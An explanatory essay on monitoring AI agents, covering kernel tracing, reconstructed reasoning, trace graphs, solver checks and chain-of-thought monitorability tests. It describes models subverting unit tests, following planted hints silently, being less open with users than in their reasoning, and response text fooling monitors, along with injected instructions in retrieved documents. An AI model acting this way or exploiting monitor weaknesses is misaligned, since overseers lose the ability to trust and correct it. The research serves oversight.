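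*AgentSight* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collects data at a much lower level. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and matches the agent's prompts with the kernel events that accompany them. Programs have to go through the kernel to access a file or start another program, so kernel tracing can catch actions that the agent's own software never logs. If a test script in the calendar repair deleted a file, the spans might show only a successful `run_tests`, while a kernel trace could show the deletion.

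As AlSayyad et al. point out, such tracing mostly ignores the meaning of what the agent is doing. But the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, so it is useful for checking that account. For example, if the agent writes "I have only read the file" in a thought, a kernel event that shows the program writing to the file would contradict it.

### Reconstructing reasoning that nobody recorded

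All these tools need a model that writes some reasoning. Many agents use models that answer directly, because written reasoning is slow and expensive. A developer could ask such a model to think step by step, but this changes the prompt and may change the answer. Rombaut and colleagues cite work in which step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Asking the model for an explanation afterwards doesn't change the answer, but models often omit what influenced the answer.

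Rombaut and colleagues built Watson, their framework for cognitive observability, to get around this. The observed agent, which they call the primary agent, runs as usual. Afterwards, a surrogate agent with the same model and sampling settings gets the original prompt and output and has to write reasoning that connects them.

It can do this in two ways. Some models are trained in fill-in-the-middle, a code-completion technique in which the model writes the text between a given beginning and end. With these models, Watson uses the prompt, followed by a request to think step by step, as the beginning and the recorded answer as the end.

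For other models, Watson uses repeated chain-of-thought. The surrogate answers the prompt with an added instruction to reason, and Watson discards the reasoning if a language model judge finds that the new answer differs from the recorded one. Both techniques guarantee reasoning that fits the answer (or that the judge rates as fitting), but not that the primary agent reached the answer that way.

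Watson therefore adds a check. It splits the original prompt into pieces, usually sentences or blocks of code, and reruns the primary agent with one piece hidden at a time. If hiding a piece greatly changes the probabilities of the output tokens, that piece mattered. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks which of three actions is morally wrong, and the model picks taking credit for a colleague's project. The sentence about taking credit scores 0.55, the white lie 0.25, and the favour to a neighbour and the instruction itself 0.10 each.

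The judge then receives a surrogate reasoning trace with the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring pieces of the prompt. It answers yes or no to whether the reasoning concentrates on the high-scoring pieces without dwelling on the low-scoring ones. If the prompt has ten pieces or fewer, both sets contain the same pieces, so the judge can rely only on their order and scores. Watson discards the traces that fail and generates more until enough pass, which in the experiments meant at least ten per task. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then summarises what the passing traces have in common.

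### What Watson's results show

In two cases, a developer used Watson's output to debug the coding agent AutoCodeRover. In the first, AutoCodeRover had to fix a bug in the web framework Django, which treated fields from different models as equal. The reconstructed reasoning kept referring to a test file. The developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, and AutoCodeRover then found the right file. In the second, the issue report named the method that needed changing, but none of the reconstructed reasoning mentioned it. A hint to focus on that method was enough to fix the problem.

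The hints worked, but it isn't clear that they required Watson. In the first case, AutoCodeRover's output already showed that it planned to change the test file, and in the second, the issue report named the method. A hint about where to look would probably help regardless of what caused the original mistake.

The larger experiments included a control for this. GPT-4o-mini criticised the agent's answer, and the agent tried again with the criticism as a hint. In one condition the critic received only the task and the answer, and in the other it also received Watson's reasoning. Rombaut and colleagues ran this on three samples of 374 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions the agent got right on the first new attempt and in at least one of three attempts.

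| Method and sample | First attempt, without → with Watson | Three attempts, without → with Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-middle, 1 | 59.4 → 58.8 | 68.2 → 66.8 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, 2 | 59.4 → 61.0 | 69.8 → 71.4 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, 3 | 60.7 → 63.3 | 71.1 → 73.5 |
| Repeated chain-of-thought, 1 | 63.6 → 61.2 | 70.9 → 73.0 |
| Repeated chain-of-thought, 2 | 63.1 → 66.0 | 71.4 → 74.3 |
| Repeated chain-of-thought, 3 | 66.3 → 67.9 | 74.3 → 77.2 |

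Nine of the twelve comparisons favoured Watson, but no difference was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.35). With 374 questions, a gain of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

The coding results are similar. The agents had to identify the faulty part of a program, and Rombaut et al. excluded cases in which the agent named no location. AutoCodeRover was right in 71 of 103 cases without Watson and 75 with it. OpenHands, another coding agent, was right in 33 of 57 cases without Watson and 34 with it. These gains weren't significant either.

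A significant gain would show that the reconstructed reasoning helped the critic, but not that it was true. Another experiment comes closer to testing whether it was. Rombaut and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, both with and without writing its reasoning before answering, and had Watson reconstruct the reasoning for the runs without it. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and a judge found the written and reconstructed reasoning equivalent for 212 of them (69%). Where the answers differed, the reasoning matched in only 3 of 67 cases.

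Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the 31% of cases that don't match may be an advantage, because a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and Watson's may be closer to the truth. But if both matches and mismatches can count in Watson's favor, the experiment can't test whether Watson is right. The comparison is also between two different runs, and a model that writes 500 words before it answers may well reach the same answer through different reasoning.

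### The plausible story and the real cause

The masking check rules out some false explanations. In the earlier case, the model copies its answer to the number puzzle from a line of notes in the prompt. Hiding that line should change the output probabilities a good deal, so the line gets a high score. A tidy derivation that never mentions the notes should then fail the check.

But the scores show only which parts of the prompt mattered, not how the model used them. In the appointment example, the patient's sentence about keeping the original slot until a new one is confirmed might get the highest score. The agent may have misread it as permission to cancel, or understood it and assumed there would be a new slot. Either mistake would produce reasoning that focuses on the same sentence, leads to the same cancellation and passes the same check. The two mistakes need different fixes, but the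 developer can't tell from Watson which one occurred.

Hiding one piece at a time can also miss text that matters. If the notes contain the solution twice, the model can copy it from whichever line is still visible, so both lines may get low scores. Rombaut and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes too, and they describe the output as a representative sample of possible reasoning. A developer would do better to treat the output as a list of hypotheses and test each one, for example by changing the suspected sentence and running the agent again.

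Watson runs after the primary agent, so it adds no delay, but it needs the exact prompt and output, the same model, and an interface that exposes token probabilities. By default, OpenTelemetry records neither the prompt nor the output.

### Reasons not to store the reasoning

The OpenTelemetry project says it leaves this content out because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. An engineer investigating slow responses at a clinic needs timings, but should not see why a patient wants to move an appointment. The prompt contains that information and the model is likely to repeat it in its reasoning, so removing names only from the prompt would not be enough.

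Storage costs can grow faster than the length of a run suggests. In Codex, each prompt normally begins with a copy of the previous one. If each of $n$ calls adds $m$ tokens to the history and each span stores the whole prompt, the total is

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

If 100 calls each add 500 tokens, the history has 50,000 tokens, but the spans hold about 2.5 million because each one repeats the earlier messages. Storing each message once avoids most of this duplication. A tree search makes many more calls per task, and Monte Carlo tree search makes the most.

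OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for recording content. By default, it records none. Developers can instead put the content on the spans, which suits test systems where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of it, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span. The separate store can have its own access rules, so an engineer can see the timings while only a smaller group can open the text.

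Even developers who opt in may not get an exact copy of the messages. OpenTelemetry allows libraries to filter or shorten them, and a hook can alter them before storage. These protections are reasonable, but they can remove the sentence that explains an action. For example, a library that keeps only the first 200 words of each message may keep the model's description of the problem but lose its decision.

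Developers have to decide whether to capture content before they know which runs will matter. If someone turns on content capture only after the clinic's agent cancels the wrong appointment, the log won't contain the reasoning behind that cancellation. Rerunning the request would produce new reasoning, which might not lead to the same mistake.

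## What would a program have to do to understand a reasoning trace?

Suppose the log does contain the whole trace, word for word. A monitor still needs something to turn that prose into claims that other software can check. "Understanding" is too vague a word to write such a program from, so it helps to split the work into six steps:

1. Cut the text into units.
2. Name what each unit does, such as planning, inferring, checking or retracting.
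3. Link each unit to the units it depends on.
4. Decide each unit's standing, i.e. whether the model asserts it, only supposes it, or has withdrawn it.
5. Tie the units to the actions and tool results they mention.
6. Combine all this into a finding that a monitor can act on.

Some monitors instead use a language model to judge the agent's behaviour directly from the raw text. The six steps are still a decent list of places where that judgement can go wrong.

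### A file that might be unused

In this invented example, an agent has to remove unused files from a web shop's code. Its trace has eight sentences. If a row includes a tool call, the agent made it right after writing the sentence in that row.

| | Sentence | Tool call and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants the dead files gone. | |
| 2 | rates_2019.csv is probably one of them. | |
| 3 | If nothing loads it, I can delete it. | `search("rates_2019")`: 1 match, `refunds.py`, line 12: `load("rates_2019.csv")` |
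| 4 | One match, in refunds.py. | |
| 5 | So it is in use after all, and deleting it would break refunds for old orders. | |
| 6 | Wait, does anything still use refunds.py? | `search("import refunds")`: 1 match, `checkout.py`, line 3 |
| 7 | Yes, checkout.py imports it. | |
| 8 | I'll leave the file alone. | |

Splitting the trace at full stops mostly works here. Sentence 5 is an exception because it contains two claims, and the search result supports only one of them. The program should split it into 5a ("it is in use after all") and 5b ("deleting it would break refunds for old orders"). Sentence 3 also has two clauses, but the program should keep them together, because "I can delete it" would look like a decision on its own. A rule based on grammar alone can't distinguish these cases, so the program has to use the rough meaning of a sentence to decide where to split it.

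Labeling the units can also go wrong. As in the appointment example, the word "wait" is misleading: in sentence 6 the model is starting a second check, not reversing anything. The reversal comes earlier, in 5a, and only the words "after all" mark it. Unit 5a is also an inference from the search result, so a scheme that allows one label per unit will record only one of its two functions.

To link the units, the program has to work out what expressions like "it" and "the file" refer to. "It" means the CSV file in sentences 3 and 5 and `refunds.py` in sentence 7. Grammatically, "the file" in sentence 8 could be either. If the program picks `refunds.py`, it will report that the agent decided to keep that script, which nobody had proposed deleting, and will record no decision about the CSV file.

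A unit's status can change after the model has written it. When the agent runs its first search, the claim in sentence 2 that `rates_2019.csv` is dead is a supposition. Two sentences later the model has withdrawn it, though the text of sentence 2 hasn't changed. So the program has to relabel sentence 2 and also keep the old label. If the agent had called `delete_file` straight after sentence 3, a monitor would need the old label to determine that the claim was still a guess at that moment.

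Sentences 4 and 7 are easy to check against the record because each repeats what a search returned. Unit 5b is harder to check because neither result mentions old orders. The reference to them is presumably a guess based on the "2019" in the file name. It may well be right, but the record doesn't support it. Sentence 8 states that the agent will do nothing, so the program can confirm it only after the run ends, by checking that the log contains no call that deletes the file.

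| Unit | What it does | Depends on | Standing at the end | Tool record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restates the task | user's request | asserted | – |
| 2 | guesses | 1 | withdrawn | first search contradicts it |
| 3 | sets a condition for deleting | 1, 2 | asserted, but only as an "if" | – |
| 4 | reports a result | first search | asserted | matches |
| 5a | infers, and retracts 2 | 4 | asserted | matches |
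| 5b | infers | 5a | asserted | nothing about old orders |
| 6 | opens a check | 5a | a question | second search follows |
| 7 | answers it | 6, second search | asserted | matches |
| 8 | decides | 5a, 5b, 7 | asserted | no later deletion |

What counts as a finding depends on why the trace is being read. A monitor for destructive actions could report that the agent considered deleting the file, found that the refund code loads it, and left it alone. No alarm is needed, although a search for "delete" or "deleting" would have flagged two sentences. A maintainer might care more about the unconfirmed remark on old orders.

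Suppose the log then shows `delete_file("rates_2019.csv")` with exit code 0. The user asked for deletions, the agent has permission to make them and the call succeeded, so a check of that call alone may find nothing wrong. But the agent had written "it is in use after all" and "I'll leave the file alone", so the call contradicts its stated decision and is a good reason to alert someone immediately.

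### Four partial methods

Existing methods do some of these steps. Lee and colleagues labelled traces by hand using the ReasoningFlow scheme, which covers the cutting, naming and linking. CoT2Graph, the method in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, uses a language model to draw the links, then tests what the resulting graphs can predict. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) labels stretches of text with categories from cognitive science. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates single steps into formal logic and checks them with a solver.

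| Method | Units | Labels | Data | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningFlow | clauses to paragraphs | 8 kinds of unit, 14 kinds of link | 30 traces on maths, chemistry and physics problems | the researchers |
| CoT2Graph | passages of at least about 100 characters | 5 kinds of link, each with a strength from 0 to 10 | traces from three open-weight models on two sets of exam-style questions | Llama-3.1-8B |
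| Cognitive elements | stretches of text that may overlap | 28 elements, each scored 0, 1 or 2 | 192,212 model traces and 1,346 human ones | GPT-4.1 |
| LogicTrack | steps in a prescribed format | valid, refuted or undecided | seven models on eight reasoning benchmarks | GPT-4o-mini translates, the solver Z3 checks |

### Cutting, naming and linking

ReasoningFlow has a sensible rule for dividing a trace. The basic unit is a sentence or a line, and an annotator splits a sentence only if its clauses would get different labels. In one chemistry trace, the model writes that it should also consider other products, "but given the structure" only one seems plausible. The part before the comma is planning and the part after it is reasoning. The split therefore depends on meaning, as sentence 5 of the file trace requires, though both halves of sentence 5 are inferences, so a strict annotator might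 not split it.

The eight labels are context, planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example and reflection. Lee and colleagues designed them for science problems, and they fit agents imperfectly. "Context" covers only text that the model had before it began to write, so a search result that arrives partway through has no obvious label.

Links in ReasoningFlow always run from an earlier unit to a later one, so they form a directed acyclic graph, in which following the links never leads back to the starting point. Lee and colleagues also require that a unit's predecessors include whatever its pronouns refer to and the definitions of all its symbols. If a unit mentions "the file", an annotator would have to decide which file it means. The rule lets someone judge a unit by reading only the units linked to it, instead of the whole trace.

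Once a trace is a graph, a program can search it for patterns. Lee et al. define verification as a pattern of three units: a claim, a later unit containing a plan to check it, and a third unit, reachable from the plan, that supports or refutes the claim. In the file trace, a program looking for this pattern would find "it is in use after all", "Wait, does anything still use refunds.py?" and "Yes, checkout.py imports it". It would probably miss the more important check, the model's first search, because the model ran that search without first writing that it would.

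ReasoningFlow also comes closest to handling a unit's standing. Annotators should judge whatever follows from an assumption as true under that assumption only. But the dataset has few cases to learn from. Its 30 traces average 44 units each, and four labels (reasoning, planning, fact and restatement) cover 91.3% of the units. That leaves roughly a hundred units for everything else, including assumptions and reflections.

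CoT2Graph replaces the human annotators, so it is far easier to use on many traces. It cuts the text at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. Every sentence in the file trace is shorter than that, so the guess that the file is dead and the withdrawal of that guess could easily end up in one unit. Llama-3.1-8B then takes every pair of units, in order, and classifies the link between them as inference, background knowledge, observation, meta-reflection (planning or checking), repetition, or none.

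The list has no link for contradiction, so a later unit could count as an observation about an earlier one whether it confirms or overturns it. CoT2Graph also merges units that repeat each other, which helps measure how much a model repeats itself. This could be a problem for an agent's trace, because a claim that the model makes, drops and then makes again would become a single unit with no record of those changes.

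Li and colleagues' taxonomy has 28 cognitive elements. Some are operations, such as verification, backtracking and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts toward a goal). Others are properties of the reasoning, such as logical coherence, or ways of organising knowledge, such as cause and effect. The rest are meta-cognitive controls for managing one's own thinking, such as self-awareness and goal management. Labelled stretches can overlap, so a unit that does two things can have two labels. For example, "it is in use after all" can be labelled as both forward chaining and backtracking.

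Li and colleagues also link the stretches, but only by position. One stretch can follow another, lie inside it, or cover nearly the same text. The links would show that the agent decided to leave the file after it looked at `checkout.py`, but not whether it decided this because of what it found there.

### What the shape of a trace predicts

CoT2Graph's main experiment asks how much a program can tell from the graph alone, with the words removed. A graph neural network gets each unit's position and pattern of links, along with the type and strength of every link. It then updates its description of each unit from the units linked to it:

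$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)} h_j^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers that describes unit $i$ after $\ell$ rounds. The sum runs over unit $i$ and every unit that links to it. $W^{(\ell)}$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the weights $\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)}$ add up to 1 and depend partly on the kind of link. After two rounds, the network averages these lists and predicts whether the trace ended in a correct answer.

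On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from the links were right for 70.5%, 65.4% and 64.8% of traces from the three models. Predictions from trace length were right for 65.9%, 57.6% and 61.4%, so the links carry some information beyond length, but not much. When five answers to each MMLU-Pro question were available, choosing the one with the highest-rated graph raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 68.3%. That gain is useful, but a monitor that misjudges three traces in ten would still be too unreliable to justify stopping an agent.

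The researchers also looked at which units drove the predictions. For traces that the network correctly marked as successful, the important units were mostly in the first 20 to 25% of the trace, where the model was setting up the problem. For traces it correctly marked as failures, they were nearer the middle and often combined many earlier units. As the paper points out, this describes what the network relied on. It doesn't show that those units caused the failures.

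The results for single steps matter more to a monitor. GPT-5 Mini had labelled each step as relevant or redundant, and as correct, partly false or false. A network using the graph recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps, but only 7.9% of the false ones and 7.0% of the partly false ones. The paper's explanation is that redundancy depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, while a false claim is usually wrong in itself. If the model had written "No, nothing imports it" as sentence 7 of the file trace, the graph could well have been the same, because the sentence would still be an answer that depends on the question before it.

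Coherence is a weak sign that a model's reasoning is correct. Li and colleagues compared people who thought aloud with 15 models on the same 30 problems. People's scores for logical coherence were 77% higher when they got the answer right than when they got it wrong. For models the gap was less than a quarter as large, because their failed traces were still coherent. Verification was a better sign, since its share of the reasoning was 71% lower in failed traces than in successful ones. Part of that difference may come from the mix of problems, as models also verify less on open-ended problems where they can't recompute an answer. Even so, a missing check seems more useful for a program to flag than an incoherent argument.

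### Checking a step with a solver

If the false steps are inside the units, a program has to test the claims in each unit. To do this with logic, Hu and colleagues make their models write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation that includes any background knowledge it relies on, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts into SMT-LIB, a formal language for logic solvers, and the solver Z3 checks the translation.

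Call the premises and explanation $\Phi$ and the conclusion $q$. Z3 looks for a situation in which everything in $\Phi$ is true and $q$ is false. If there is none, then $q$ follows:

$$\Phi \models q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Phi \cup \{\neg q\} \text{ is unsatisfiable.}$$

This can find real gaps. When the agent concludes that the CSV file is in use, it knows that `refunds.py` loads the file, and it presumably assumes that a file is in use if a program in use loads it. From these premises the solver can still construct a counterexample, in which `refunds.py` is itself dead code. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow yet. Once the second search adds that the shop still uses `refunds.py`, no counterexample remains. (Strictly, the agent should also check that the shop uses `checkout.py`.)

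But the agent never wrote down the premise about what makes a file "in use". Somebody has to supply it, and a generous premise can make almost any step valid. Hu and colleagues therefore score a step $s$ on two things:

$$\text{SBR}(s) = \lambda R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{verify}}$$

$R_{\text{verify}}$ is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation stays malformed after several tries, and a value in between if Z3 can't decide. $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ is 1 only if the translated premises come from the problem, any added common-sense assumptions are acceptable, and the premises don't contradict one another. A step that scores below 0.8, or lowers the running average below 0.5, goes back to the model to be rewritten. After two failed attempts, the best-scoring version is accepted.

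With this loop, the average share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed verification fell from 37.3% to 19.0%, and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that share fell from 62.7% to 54.8%, while accuracy was nearly unchanged (81.0% to 81.1%).

Gemini's results suggest that "unverified" often doesn't mean "wrong". On ProntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles about chains of categories, Gemini answered 99% of questions correctly, although 64% of its steps failed verification before any rewriting. GPT-5-nano answered all of them correctly, and only 11% of its steps failed. The translator or the solver probably couldn't process the way Gemini wrote its steps, since Gemini is unlikely to have answered so many questions correctly if most of its steps were wrong. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers without any steps, which counted as 100% unverified, and 88% of its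 answers were right.

A monitor that treated every unverified step as an error would therefore produce many false alarms. A refuted step, where the solver proves the opposite of the model's conclusion, is much stronger evidence of an error, so it would make sense to report it separately.

### From the reasoning to the action

None of these methods was built around tool calls, so a monitor has to connect the prose with what the agent did. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM to do this. One of its two layers holds the things an agent can draw on, such as its tools, prompts and long-term memory. The other holds the inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations from a run. Links connect the layers, so an auditor can see which tool a decision led to or which stored memory the reasoning used.

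The example in Agent-BOM is a file deletion. The same call may carry out a user's request or come from a malicious instruction in a document the agent retrieved, and an ordinary log of calls seldom shows which. An auditor using Agent-BOM starts from a suspicious point, traces its sources backwards and its effects forwards, and then checks attributes along the path, such as whether the user had confirmed the action. In the file trace, an auditor working backwards from a deletion would find "I'll leave the file alone" and see that it contradicts the action.

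The researchers built a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent environment, and used it to reconstruct four staged attacks. These demonstrations used known attacks, so they don't show how often the method would catch an unknown one or raise a false alarm. The graph has separate nodes for reasoning and decisions, so the method, like AgentOps, needs a way to sort paragraphs that mix the two.

### How reliable are the labels?

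Units and labels are partly conventions. "Wait, does anything still use refunds.py?" is a planning unit in ReasoningFlow because it starts a check. In the cognitive taxonomy it would count as verification, and CoT2Graph would probably attach it to the earlier text by a meta-reflection link. All three choices are defensible, so researchers usually label traces with a fixed set of guidelines. Li and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4.1 definitions, typical signs, a scoring rubric and worked examples for each of their 28 elements. Such guidelines make labels consistent enough to compare traces under the same scheme, but they can't show that the scheme is right, and counts from different schemes shouldn't go in the same chart.

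Annotation by a language model also costs money. CoT2Graph considers every pair of units, or $n(n-1)/2$ pairs for $n$ units. The nine units of the file trace give 36 pairs, an average ReasoningFlow trace of 44 units gives 946, and a long run with 400 units gives 79,800. According to the CoT2Graph paper, this limits the method's use on long traces.

The labels may vary between runs too. An analyst can repeat the annotation and keep the majority label. If each run is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

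$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94.$$

The runs' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that misreads "the file" once will probably misread it the same way again, and then the three runs use three times the compute to agree on the wrong answer. Repetition is therefore more useful for finding unstable labels than for confirming that a label is correct.

People have to check a sample of the annotations to assess whether they are correct. CoT2Graph's annotations agreed with a human comparison on 85.3% of 95 links, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance. By most conventions 0.82 is very good. But 95 links is about a tenth of the pairs in one average ReasoningFlow trace, and with a sample this small, the true agreement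 could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%.

If both figures come from the same comparison, they also imply that chance agreement, $p_e$, was only about 0.18, which happens when the kinds of link are fairly evenly mixed. In a real trace most pairs of units probably have no link, so the annotator mainly has to avoid inventing links, and the sample may be a poor test of that.

Small errors also add up. To conclude that the agent left the CSV file alone for a good reason, a program must get at least four links right: from the search result to "in use after all", from there back to the withdrawn guess, from the second check to the decision, and from "the file" to `rates_2019.csv`. If each link has an independent 85% chance of being right, all four are right only 52% of the time. A monitor should therefore show the sentences behind a finding, so that a person can read them and judge the finding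 for themselves.

It would help to know how well people agree when labeling traces, since we can't expect a program to do better. Lee and colleagues annotated the ReasoningFlow traces themselves and give no agreement figure in their account of the dataset. In a related task, two people and GPT-4.1 judged which of the 28 cognitive elements a research paper had targeted, with a moderate intraclass correlation of 0.593. Traces may be easier or harder to label than papers.

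Translating a trace into logic can also change its meaning. A translator could easily turn "rates_2019.csv is probably one of them" into a plain statement that the file is unused. The solver would then report a contradiction with "it is in use after all", although the model had only made a guess and then revised it. Z3 proves things about the formulas, so its proofs apply to the trace only if the formulas match the sentences. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini writes the formulas and also judges whether the premises are acceptable, under instructions to be lenient, so one misreading could get through both steps. A person could check the translation by comparing a sample of sentences with their formulas. Hu and colleagues' results don't include such a comparison, so we can't tell how many of the unverified steps were translation errors.

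A well-formed graph can still contain a false step. For an agent, the best way to catch one is to check it against the tool record, which often takes little computation. If the model had written "No, nothing imports it", a program could compare this with the results of the second search and find the match in `checkout.py`. Once the program has identified which call the sentence is about, it doesn't need a graph or solver. This method works only for claims that the record covers, so it can't check claims about old orders.

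It also can't show that the agent acted on what it wrote. Psychologists had the same difficulty with people who think aloud. According to Li and colleagues, they coded each remark as a mental operation and compared it with an independent record of what the person did. With a model, an experimenter can also alter the trace and rerun the agent, as in the number puzzle. Here the experimenter would replace "One match, in refunds.py" with "No matches" and change the search result to agree. If the agent still leaves the file alone, the search was probably not the reason.

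## How much can a monitor learn from a chain of thought?

A monitor that watches thousands of runs a day doesn't have time to alter each trace and rerun the agent. It usually has to read what the model wrote and guess what it did or will do. Researchers can measure how accurate those guesses are without first settling whether the chain of thought is faithful.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, released by OpenAI in December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a model that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that cannot read French.

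### Tests with known answers

Scoring a monitor's guesses requires knowing the truth about each run, such as whether a hint influenced the model. Nobody can look this up directly, so Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test that get around the problem.

Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and its unit tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted the tests. Researchers therefore know whether the model cheated and can check whether the monitor works it out.

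Process tests use problems that have only a few routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid solutions, which use the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation with hyperbolic identities. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these, so the monitor should be able to find one in the chain. (A model that discovered a fourth route would count as unmonitorable, however clearly it explained itself.)

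Intervention tests compare runs with and without some change to the input. A simple one adds a line to a multiple-choice question, saying that a Stanford professor indicated the answer is D. If the model picks D much more often with this line than without it, the line caused the difference, and the monitor should find signs of that in the chain. More realistic versions add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or say that the user wrote an anecdote the model has to judge. The researchers tell the monitor that every run contained the change, even when it didn't, so that the monitor's prompts differ only in what the model wrote.

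### How the score works

For most of these tests, the score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other runs that it leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. In process tests, Guan and colleagues set TNR to 1, because a model with a wrong answer may still have followed a valid route and slipped in the arithmetic.

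More familiar scores change with how often a model misbehaves, which makes it hard to compare models. For example, a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.99 if half the runs are bad but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

The disadvantage of g-mean² is that it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor correctly classifies 95% of the bad runs and 95% of the good ones. Its g-mean² is 0.90, a high score, but over 100,000 runs it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise 4,995 false alarms. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic, though they say false alarms have not been a major bottleneck when they monitor OpenAI's own coding agents.

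Intervention tests need a different true positive rate, because some models would have picked D without the hint. Let $X=1$ if the prompt contains the hint, $Y=1$ if the model picks the hinted answer, and $Z=1$ if the monitor flags the run. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is

$$R = \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)}.$$

The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least this share, and proportionally less if it flags fewer:

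$$\text{TPR}_{mc} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}1)}{R}\right), \qquad \text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{mc}\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{X=1}\,\text{TNR}_{X=0}}.$$

Suppose the model picks D in 25 of 100 runs without the hint and in 85 of 100 runs with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 answers, so $R = 60/85 \approx 0.71$. If the monitor flags 51 of the 85, its raw rate is 0.60 and $\text{TPR}_{mc} = 0.60/0.71 \approx 0.85$. Suppose it also wrongly flags 3 of the 15 hint runs that ended in another answer (a TNR of 0.80) and 2 of the 100 runs without a hint (a TNR of 0.98). The monitor's score is then $0.85 \times \sqrt{0.80 \times 0.98} \approx 0.75$.

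This favors the monitor, because 60 is only a minimum. A model that follows the hint in 80 runs and guesses in the other 20 would also pick D about 85 times, but the hint would have caused 80 of those answers. A monitor could miss 20 of them and still get the maximum sensitivity score. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, the metric uses observed outcomes, but whether the hint caused an answer depends on what would have happened without it. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended questions, where a model rarely gives the hinted answer by chance.

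### What reading the chain adds

In most of the tests, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. It saw the chain alone, the actions and outputs alone (tool calls, tool results and the final answer), or everything. It did much better with only the chain than with only the actions and outputs, and generally did best with everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes the chain's advantage as substantial in almost every setting.

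A monitor needs to see both the agent's reasoning and its actions to catch a contradiction like the one in the web shop, where the agent deleted a file it had decided to keep. But more text can also mislead a monitor. While monitoring training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where text in the agent's final response fooled their monitors.

The advantage varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, was the least monitorable model when the monitor read its chain, but it was relatively monitorable when the monitor saw only its actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so they may be better at reading the chains of other OpenAI models. Because many developers return summaries instead of the full chain, Guan and colleagues could include only three models from outside OpenAI, and they tested those three only on tasks without tools.

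Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, but the models that wrote more were also doing more of their reasoning in text, so padding a chain wouldn't necessarily help. OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", with the original chain still in its context. This improved monitoring, but less when the monitor could read only the model's answer and not the new chain of thought, which means the models were less open with the user than in their reasoning.

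In the two large reinforcement learning runs that Guan and colleagues examined, monitorability rose early and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. Rewarding a model for successful outputs, as reinforcement learning does, could plausibly have made its chains harder to read. Monitorability largely tracked the length of the chains. Two runs are a small sample, and the researchers expect that stronger pressure to be brief could teach a model to compress its reasoning.

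Larger models have more capacity to reason without writing anything down. To test whether this makes them harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models that differed by a factor of about a hundred in the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Often a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, and nearly as capable, though it used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

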